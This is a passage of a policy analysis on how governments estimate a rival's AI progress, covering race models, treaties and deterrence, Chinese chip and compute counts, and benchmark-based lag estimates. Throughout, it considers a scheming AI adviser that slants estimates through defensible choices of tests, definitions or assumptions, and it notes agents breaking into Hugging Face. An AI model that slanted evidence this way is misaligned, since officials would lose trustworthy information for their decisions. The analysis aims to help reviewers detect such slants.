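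OpenAI's wording is clearly better for guarding against slanted estimates. Its drawback is that a company that demands proof will sometimes stay cautious after a reckless competitor really has changed the situation. The commitments in Anthropic's appendix are a minimum, since Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover.

Neither company would need an intelligence agency to tell it about a model like K3. But to learn about a secret project run by the Chinese state, either might well have to rely on what the American government was willing to share. A slanted estimate could then lead a company to loosen its safeguards without any official deciding that it should. Anthropic's policy recognises a version of this problem. For models able to automate research, it recommends that developers analysing threats from AI consider whether AI systems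 have manipulated much of the key evidence. It would make sense to consider the same possibility for evidence about competitors.

People disagree about how much the February rewrite changed. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that earlier versions had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about constraints is better than retaining promises the company wouldn't follow in practice, but raises the concern that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken theirs.

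There is also evidence that a leading company can slow down without first determining how far ahead it is. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes these decisions to a break-in by the company's own agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and to early signs that an upcoming model had dangerous hacking abilities. It doesn't mention rivals' progress. By November the company was still pausing some training and holding back models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its leaders may have privately thought they could delay safely. But the episode is evidence against the view that competition makes every pause impossible, which is useful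 to know when an AI system makes that claim. The August announcement also promised changes to the Preparedness Framework, so the clause on competitors may be changed or removed.

### An exercise with an alarming estimate

RAND, an American policy research institute, has explored how a president's advisers might react to an alarming estimate. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario. In each, a simulated national security adviser led the discussion, and participants had to recommend a course of action to the president.

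Participants began with reports from American intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second round, they learned that a leading American company had crossed a performance threshold it called AGI and wanted direct government support.

Participants often recommended investing in AI and relaxing energy regulations. They also saw opportunities to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They wanted the government to understand advanced AI in both America and China better, and to have a framework for working with the companies building it. They disagreed about how to deal with China. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured countering its progress or speeding up America's, while those who put more weight on safety were willing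 to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China.

Their advice depended heavily on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who did wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant cutting short the government's usual procedures. They also took options that might destabilise relations with China more seriously. Their advice also depended on how long they thought they had to act, which depended on what they meant by AGI.

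It is encouraging that the participants discussed whether the technical claims behind the Chinese timetable and the American company's request were true. But a scheming adviser could also learn from the exercise which estimates to slant. Whether China's programme would take 12 months or 36 would probably have mattered more than whether China was spending $200 billion or $150 billion, and a model could shift the apparent deadline just by adopting a looser definition of AGI.

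We can't tell from the exercise how much the intelligence reports influenced the advice, because all six runs opened with them. Participants might have recommended relaxing energy regulations anyway. A better test would give otherwise identical groups no report, a report of a 12-month programme, or a report of a 36-month one, and compare their recommendations. It would also vary whether the news was secret or public. In an article about RAND's exercises, Girven writes that China "announces" the programme, which would remove much of the doubt about its intentions that a secret report leaves open.

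### Two models of a race

Two mathematical models of technology races suggest that knowing more about a rival only sometimes helps a government make better decisions, even when the information is perfectly accurate.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

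A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities run from 0 to μ, and a larger μ means that skill matters more compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which matters a lot if μ is 1 and much less if μ is 10.

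If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they choose the same safety level s, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is d × s × e/μ. The expected loss is d/2, because the risk of disaster rises by d in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(2e), so both teams choose that level, or full safety if it exceeds 1.

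If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's, a strong team expects to win and can be more careful, while a weak one takes more risk. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of s = x/(1 + e), again with a ceiling of 1. The stronger team always wins, so the winner is weak only if both teams are. This becomes less likely as μ grows, so the danger falls. But if μ and the enmity e are both 1, even the strongest possible winner runs a 50 per cent risk of disaster.

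If both capabilities are public, only the gap between them, g, matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by lowering its own safety to just under s − g, so winning would be worth about s − g to it. Losing would be worth s × (1 − e), where e is enmity, since the leader's AI might still work. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s − g is more than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > g/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at g/e. With enmity at 1 and a gap of 0.3, it takes a 70 per cent risk of disaster to stay in front. With a gap of 1 or more, it takes no risk.

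Putting numbers into the formulas for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but governments with laboratories and spies can't choose it, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. For bitter rivals (e = 1), knowing about each other raises the risk or leaves it unchanged. For milder rivals (e = 0.5), it lowers the risk when recklessness matters a lot and raises it slightly when skill matters more.

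The model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins, but real research involves more luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up for two states but use the scores to set each state's probability of winning. A state with score k beats a rival with score j with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m(k − j))), where m is what they call the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6 and over 99 per cent if m is 50.

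Public knowledge leads states to compete less if they discover a wide gap, and to cut corners if they discover a narrow one. The second effect is larger only if the race is very decisive. In an example with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge increases the danger when m is above 6 and reduces it when m is below 6. When luck plays a large part, cutting safety adds little to the chance of winning, so two states that know they are level can both be more careful. Danger also rises when the loser's experiments can cause a disaster as well as the winner's, because each state then benefits less from its own caution.

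Decisiveness is how much a small edge in spending or talent affects who builds AGI first. It is easy to confuse with the value of winning, but a country might gain enormous power by building AGI first even if a small edge does little to determine the winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works. Decisiveness in AI therefore probably depends on whether AGI mainly needs more of what laboratories already do. If it does, publishing accurate evidence of a narrow gap could be harmful.

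Four historical cases illustrate the model. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, America knew that its rival was slightly ahead and sped up its own programme. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons secret and set off no race. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states far behind in nuclear weapons don't try to catch up. When the American air force wrongly believed in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, America built them quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4.

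Four cases, one for each combination of a wide or narrow gap with public or private information, are enough to illustrate the model but not to test it. The missile case also fits awkwardly, because the problem there was a false belief about the gap, and in both models states may lack information but never have wrong information.

That is the main limit on using the models to study slants, but we can extend the simpler one. Suppose two bitter rivals have a true gap of 0.3. A leader that estimates the gap accurately runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If a slant makes the leader think the gap is only 0.1, it cuts its safety to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 per cent. If the leader instead thinks the gap is 0.5, it raises its safety to 0.5. A laggard that knows the truth can then win with a safety level just under 0.2, so the leader loses and the risk still rises, to just over 80 per cent. Only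 a much larger overestimate reduces the risk. If the leader thinks the gap is 0.9, the risk falls to just over 40 per cent, though the leader still loses.

So an agency shouldn't conclude from these models that it can safely do without accurate estimates. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a state that overestimates its rival invests too much in speed, which raises the risk. The models are more useful as a warning about who should see an accurate estimate. The president might need to know that China is close, but announcing it publicly could lead both countries to speed up.

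### Treaties and sabotage

Countries that signed a treaty to slow down AI would be tempted to cheat. RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two partners has a reason to betray the other, although both would do better if neither did. If each country expects the other to keep racing, both keep racing. A government's decision to sign the treaty, and later to stay in it, can therefore depend on its estimate of what the rival is secretly doing.

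The size of the gap between rivals affects what a treaty could offer. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a bargain in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being first is worth a great deal, the two can avoid a race only at certain sizes of gap. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, so the leader has time to make its own technology safer. Slanted intelligence that made the laggard look more capable or more hostile could convince the leader that it had no such time and no reason to negotiate.

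*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes another way to hold rivals back. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a great power would sabotage any rival's attempt to gain permanent dominance through AI. It might start by secretly tampering with training, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres and their power supplies, and bomb them as a last resort. If every country expects this, none should try to gain such dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the cold war's mutual assured destruction, and think something like it already exists.

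To deter a rival's AI project, a country has to threaten to act before the project succeeds, so it must estimate how close the project is to success. Nuclear deterrence differs because the country threatens to retaliate after an attack, when it will usually be obvious that one has taken place.

A slanted estimate can change whether a government should attack a rival. Suppose a government puts its losses from the rival's success at 100 and its losses from attacking to prevent this, including retaliation, at 30, and that an attack would certainly work. It should attack if it thinks the rival's chance of success is above 30 per cent. American intelligence agencies officially use "unlikely" for anything from 20 to 45 per cent. An honest analyst could therefore use the word to mean 25 per cent and a slanted one could use it to mean 40, though only the higher figure would justify an attack.

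Timing matters as well as probability. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe (2016) in which a strong state gets only imprecise information about a weaker one's weapons programme. In the model, the estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than the programme's existence does. If that carries over to AI, the estimated completion date could be the most dangerous part of a report on a Chinese project.

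An estimate slanted too high might prompt an attack on a project that posed no threat, while one slanted too low might keep the government from noticing a dangerous project until it was too late to stop it. Deterrence also depends on how much the country building the AI thinks its rival can see. If a model told Chinese leaders that America had noticed nothing, they might continue a project they would otherwise have stopped.

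To reduce the risk of misunderstanding, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and consider inspections. These measures would help most with large buildings, which are hard to hide. They would help less with a research breakthrough that let an existing data centre produce much better AI, because the data centre would look much the same from outside. The deterrent is therefore probably weakest against fast progress from better methods, which may be what a government would most want to stop.

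CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends that the American government prepare for such a decision by tracking the inputs to AGI and running an exercise on when and how America might intervene to stop China from developing it. It also suggests preparing to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour a plan that relies less on knowing who is ahead. They think an all-out race comes from the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their strategy, the United States would develop defences against military uses of a rival's AI and make its own AI industry harder to disrupt, however progress toward AGI turned out. The government would still need to know which weapons to defend against, but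 it could misjudge China's progress by several months without starting a war or missing its only chance to prevent a disaster.

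## Estimating a rival's chips and computing power

Compute depends mainly on chips, which analysts can in principle count, but published figures for a single Chinese company differ by a factor of four. American officials estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party was still citing that ceiling in 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts Huawei's 2025 production at 800,000. The market researcher IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei AI chips shipped that year, according to HWSW's *Megcsipkedték a kínai gyártók az Nvidiát a helyi piacon*.

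Foreign parts probably explain more of the gap than the word "advanced" does. If officials left out older models, that might explain some of the gap, but only some of it, because Epoch AI's accounts include roughly 610,000 units of Huawei's best chip of the time, the Ascend 910C, from late 2024 and 2025. A teardown of a 910C found processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korean companies. The committee reports that TSMC had made nearly three million such dies for a Chinese firm, Sophgo, which passed them to Huawei. Each 910C uses two, so that was enough for over a million chips. If the officials counted only what Chinese factories could produce, their estimate may have been accurate for those factories but left out three-quarters of Huawei's supply.

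An AI model helping with a draft could therefore have cited either 200,000 or 800,000 from a respectable source. The lower figure suggests that export controls are working well, while the higher one suggests that chips are getting past them.

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Huawei chips. Baptista and Pan reported in October, in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, that IDC had counted 572,000 Huawei shipments in the first half of the year. Doubling that gives 1.1 million, so Huawei would need a much stronger second half to reach Epoch AI's figure. In September 2025, The News International's *Huawei to double output of top AI chip in 2026* reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs and 1.6 million dies in 2026. A reader who mistook dies for chips would roughly double the estimate.

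### From wafers to finished chips

An estimate of domestic output usually starts with wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print many dies. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Analysts then have to guess how many of these wafers go to Huawei and what share of the dies work, known as the yield.

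Defects land roughly at random, so yield falls exponentially with the size of the die. If D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area, the yield is e^(−D × A). In an example from Epoch AI, 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. At the same defect rate, the yield would be about 35 per cent for the 400-square-millimetre dies in the newer Ascend 950, and 18 per cent for the 665-square-millimetre dies in the 910C.

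Suppose Huawei gets 5,000 wafers a month, each with room for 140 Ascend 950 dies. Each chip needs two dies, and perhaps 80 per cent of chips survive packaging, the step that joins the dies to memory. Huawei would finish about 1.2 million chips a year with a yield of 35 per cent, or about 670,000 with a yield of 20 per cent. SMIC also takes around eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three at TSMC for similar technology, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. A production line that opens in June therefore adds no finished chips that year.

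Memory is now a tighter limit than wafers. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory dies stacked beside the processor, and Chinese manufacturers are only beginning to make it in quantity. Epoch AI built its 2026 estimate from the memory Huawei could get:

| Memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory of another type | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
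| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Counting only the Chinese high-bandwidth memory would give about a sixth of the total. The figures for smuggled memory, which Epoch AI calls highly speculative, are based on unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors and an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte.

### Performance per chip

Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed, usually in 8-bit arithmetic, by that of the H100, which the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents.

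Peak speed can mislead, because weak software or slow memory leaves a chip idle. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that the 910C performs 60 per cent as well as an H100, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The figures in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* imply 77 per cent, and the House committee calls the two chips comparable. The 650,000 910Cs that ChinaTalk counts would therefore equal 390,000, 500,000 or 650,000 H100s, depending on the estimate used.

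The choice of measure matters even more when comparing the Ascend 950 with current American chips. Nvidia's B300 does nearly seven times as much arithmetic per second as the 950, but moves data to and from memory only twice as fast as the better version of the 950. Both comparisons are accurate, but arithmetic speed tends to matter more for training a model and memory speed for generating its answers. Before accepting either comparison, an analyst should ask whether the decision depends on training or on generating answers.

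### Legal imports and smuggling

Analysts know most about legal imports, because the sellers publish accounts. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria estimated that China had legally bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 395,000 to 570,000. The purchases included about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with export controls. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, though Zakaria thinks an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models.

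The count for 2026 depends partly on whether chips held in Hong Kong count as China's. In January, America began licensing sales of the H200, which is about as fast as an H100 at arithmetic and has better memory. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that the rule could allow up to a million chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Most licensed chips have to stay in Hong Kong, which can't power them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Including the 600,000 would more than double the count of legal imports.

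Estimates of smuggling are much rougher. CNAS (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from under 20,000 to nearly 800,000. It drew partly on a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for banned chips and implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. Zakaria extended the work through 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.35 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

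Epoch AI started by adding up the chips involved in public allegations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about 90% of that total. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and Bloomberg reported that chips appeared to be missing from data centres belonging to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company.

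Epoch AI then guessed that 10 to 80 per cent of smuggling comes to light, with a median of 25 per cent. If every allegation were true, 300,000 known H100-equivalents would imply a total of 375,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent, 1.2 million at 25 per cent and 3 million at 10 per cent. Epoch AI's final range is narrower because the organisation discounts doubtful allegations and blends in a second estimate based on the number of Chinese resellers and how much each one sells.

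Nobody has measured the detection rate. Epoch AI bases its median estimate on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which it considers closer comparisons than drug smuggling. A model with a reason to raise or lower the estimated total could argue for a different comparison without disputing the evidence about chips.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). He said the problem lay with "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). In her opening statement, Senator Elizabeth Warren said Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in Shanghai (Hendrix, *Transcript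 of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Huang said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating (The Korea Times, 2026).

Huang's admission is good evidence that smuggling is real, because it went against Nvidia's interest, but it does little to narrow the range. Resolving the dispute over Megaspeed could narrow it more. If the company turned out to have smuggled nothing, Epoch AI's total of alleged diversions would fall by about 40 per cent.

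### Rented foreign capacity

Chinese companies also use chips that never enter China. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s, and that such deals were legal as of May. The House committee describes a project in Malaysia with about 36,000 B200s for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per B200, the chips in the two deals are equivalent to about 128,000 H100s.

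Zakaria estimates all rented capacity at 1,026,000, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. These two deals would cover only an eighth of the middle figure. The rest comes from other known projects, estimated ranges for data centres elsewhere, and a multiplier for undiscovered deals. Zakaria asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say. Another analysis, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, starts its upper bound from the roughly 9 million H100-equivalents available to rent worldwide.

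People also disagree about whether the rented chips can be used for large training runs. Zakaria thinks that delays over long distances probably rule this out. That objection looks weak, because the chips in a training run mostly need to communicate with each other, and the committee cites reports that Alibaba was training its latest models in South-East Asia.

On 16 November the American government moved to restrict chip exports to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. This may reduce how much such access Chinese companies rent, but it also gives those that still rent a reason to hide it, which could make future estimates less reliable.

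### Working out the total

An analyst can estimate how much compute China is using at a given moment by adding up the four sources in H100-equivalents and multiplying by the share in use, because many chips are in transit, waiting for installation or idle between training runs. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino puts that share at 10 to 30 per cent, with a central guess of 20.

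The table combines that guess with Zakaria's figures for the end of 2025. With every input at its middle value, China has 2.84 million H100-equivalents and is using 568,000. The last column shows how the amount in use changes when one input moves to its low or high value and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
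| Legal imports | 395,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 | 555,000–590,000 |
| Domestic chips | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 | 500,000–608,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 194,000 | 452,000 | 1,345,000 | 517,000–747,000 |
| Rented abroad | 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,800,000 | 483,000–723,000 |
| Share in use | 10% | 20% | 30% | 284,000–853,000 |

The share of chips in use affects the total more than twice as much as any count of chips does. The counts of rented and smuggled chips matter about equally, though smuggling matters more if Epoch AI's range replaces Zakaria's. Domestic production gets much of the public attention but matters less than either. The estimate of what China is using runs from about 175,000 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, depending on whether every input is set low or high.

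The share in use therefore leaves the most room for a slant. Corvino based the range on conversations and commonly proposed figures. An analyst could write 15 per cent or 25 per cent, both well inside the range, and get 426,000 or 711,000. A reviewer would have little evidence to dispute either.

The same assumption can also push estimates in opposite directions, depending on the method. Corvino estimated how many chips China must own from the compute that its chatbots, surveillance systems and other uses seem to need. In that calculation, a share of 10 per cent gives 5.6 million H100-equivalents and a share of 30 per cent gives 1.9 million. A low share therefore makes China look stronger under this method but weaker under one that starts from chips, so a reviewer has to check the method as well as the number.

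Corvino's central estimate was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly Zakaria's. The two had not compared notes, but their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because Corvino seems to have counted some idle chips twice. Corvino estimated that 237,000 H100-equivalents were running models at any moment, divided by 55 per cent to allow for idle chips in working data centres, and added 128,000 for training. Corvino then divided the total by 20 per cent, defined as the share of all China's chips that are doing anything. Dividing only the compute that is running, about 271,000 H100-equivalents with training averaged over the year, by 20 per cent gives 1.4 million, half of Zakaria's figure.

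The ends of Zakaria's range for China's total stock, 1.8 to 4.8 million, are almost exactly the sums of the four low values and the four high values. If the errors in the four estimates were independent, the estimates would rarely all be too low or all be too high, so a 90 per cent range would be narrower, perhaps 2.2 to 4 million. But if an agency relied on one AI model to help with all four, the model could push them all in the same direction, and the agency would have less reason to trust the narrower range.

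### Physical checks and how late they come

Satellite images can show a data centre's size and cooling equipment, and infrared sensors can show how much heat it gives off. Analysts can use both to estimate the site's power use, which limits how many chips it can run. If a site uses 100 megawatts and each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling (a round figure for illustration), it can run about 67,000 chips. Analysts can't tell from power use alone how fast the chips are or whether the customer using them is Chinese or Malaysian.

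Changes in power use may also reveal what the chips are doing. Training tends to cause large, coordinated peaks, while running finished models uses less power, and uses it more evenly, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). This is one of the few physical clues to the share of chips in use. But this method works best with a meter at the site, and the operator might disguise one kind of work as the other.

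Customs records can help check estimates of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the whole difference were AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the difference may come from ordinary servers or bookkeeping, and the records miss anything that smugglers declared as other goods.

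Inspectors can also count chips on site. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres, so Epoch AI treats the other 50,000 or so as possibly diverted. The method fails if the owner refuses entry, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that some inspections of Megaspeed's shipments were blocked. In China, American officials need permission to check chipmaking equipment, which can take months to get, and Chinese security staff escort them. Nvidia plans to use tracking software called Fleet Intelligence, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*.

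Teardowns identify who made a chip's parts, as they did for the 910C, but they can't show how many of the chips Huawei has. A newer technique is to look for traces of the hardware in a finished model. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that researchers found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models which suggest that the developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. This is useful evidence of which chips they used, but they could have rented them legally abroad.

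None of these checks reveals the terms of a private cloud contract or how many chips are in a warehouse. SMIC's yield is also hard to observe from outside, though a sample of finished chips may provide some evidence.

Evidence about a rival's chips often emerges too late to inform the decisions that depend on it. Huawei had been under a strict American export ban since 2020, but researchers didn't identify TSMC's dies in its AI chips until October 2024. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later. In December 2026, it was still unclear whether Megaspeed had smuggled anything. After 2025 had ended, news of the Supermicro case alone raised Zakaria's median estimate of that year's smuggling from 240,000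 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

In August 2026, Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, recommended that American intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring foreign compute. The agencies would find out where rivals keep large numbers of chips and how they use them, much as they track nuclear material to support international inspectors. The proposed methods include intercepted communications, human sources, satellite images, infrared sensing and tracking chips through the supply chain. The main argument is that inspecting declared data centres under a treaty is of little use if the other side has secret ones. Monitoring would also help without a treaty, because an agency could use its own measurements to check an estimate that an AI model had assembled from public sources. Finding large data centres is probably easier than learning how much of the time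 their chips are working, and intercepts and human sources would be most valuable for the second task.

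## Estimating what a rival's models can do

Evaluators test a rival's models to find out what it has trained, since estimates of its computing power indicate only what it could train. The evidence from tests is better than the evidence on chips because several leading Chinese companies let anyone download and run their models. Even so, published estimates of how far one Chinese model trailed America's best in spring 2026 ranged from two to eight months, and much of the disagreement came from the choice of tests.

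### From test scores to months

An evaluator chooses a set of tests, runs American and Chinese models on them, combines each model's results into one score, and looks for the older American model whose score a Chinese model matches. The lag is the time between the two models' release dates.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, combines the results with item response theory, a method from human exams that treats models as students and tasks as questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures. On its published scale, an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

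CAISI (2026) applied this to DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. V4 Pro scored 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, those scores imply that Opus 4.6 would succeed 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 93 per cent. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

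V4 Pro's score had a 95 per cent margin of error of 28 points either way. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the best American score rose by about 460 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or 54 points a month. At that rate, 28 points is only about two weeks of progress. But the margin covers only the uncertainty in fitting a score to these particular tests, and a different set of tests could change the estimate by months.

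### Choosing the tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro

The report gives scores on nine tests in five subjects. Two of the tests are not public, so developers are much less likely to have trained on the questions.

| Subject | Test | Public? | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
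| Software | PortBench | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience | Yes | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Yes | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Yes | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but did far worse in hacking. A single ability score averages over such differences, so it depends on the mix of subjects. CAISI weights each subject equally, as do the simple averages below.

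| Tests counted | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 63.1 | 70.7 | 83.1 |
| Without the two non-public tests | 71.1 | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| Without those two and the hacking test | 84.1 | 84.7 | 88.9 |

Dropping the non-public tests cuts V4 Pro's gap with Opus 4.6 from 7.7 points to 4. Very roughly, that would reduce the lag from eight months to five or six. Dropping the hacking test as well makes the two models nearly equal. Since Opus 4.6 was only about two months old, an analyst could then report a lag of two months using only accurate scores.

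The six remaining tests are poor at separating any models because even weaker ones get most of the questions right. GPT-5.4 mini, a small model that CAISI places 511 points below GPT-5.5, averages 81.7 on them, only about seven points less.

DeepSeek's own results were similar. CAISI judged that, on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), makes a more modest claim, putting the lag at "approximately 3 to 6 months". A language model that summarised the dispute as DeepSeek's two months against CAISI's eight would therefore overstate DeepSeek's claim, even if it cited an American government report for both numbers.

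CAISI's eight-month estimate deserves more weight than the two-month one, because the centre committed to its tests before seeing the results. That prevents anyone from picking tests by their scores, but someone who already knows the rival's weak subjects could still propose a list that favours them. The hacking score should also be treated with caution, since CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the tasks and estimated the rest. Because the hacking test is public, secrecy can't fully explain why V4 Pro did worse on the tests that DeepSeek left out. The model may have been weaker at hacking.

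### What other evaluators found

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), but it tested only hacking ability. In those tests, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the closed ones by four to seven months.

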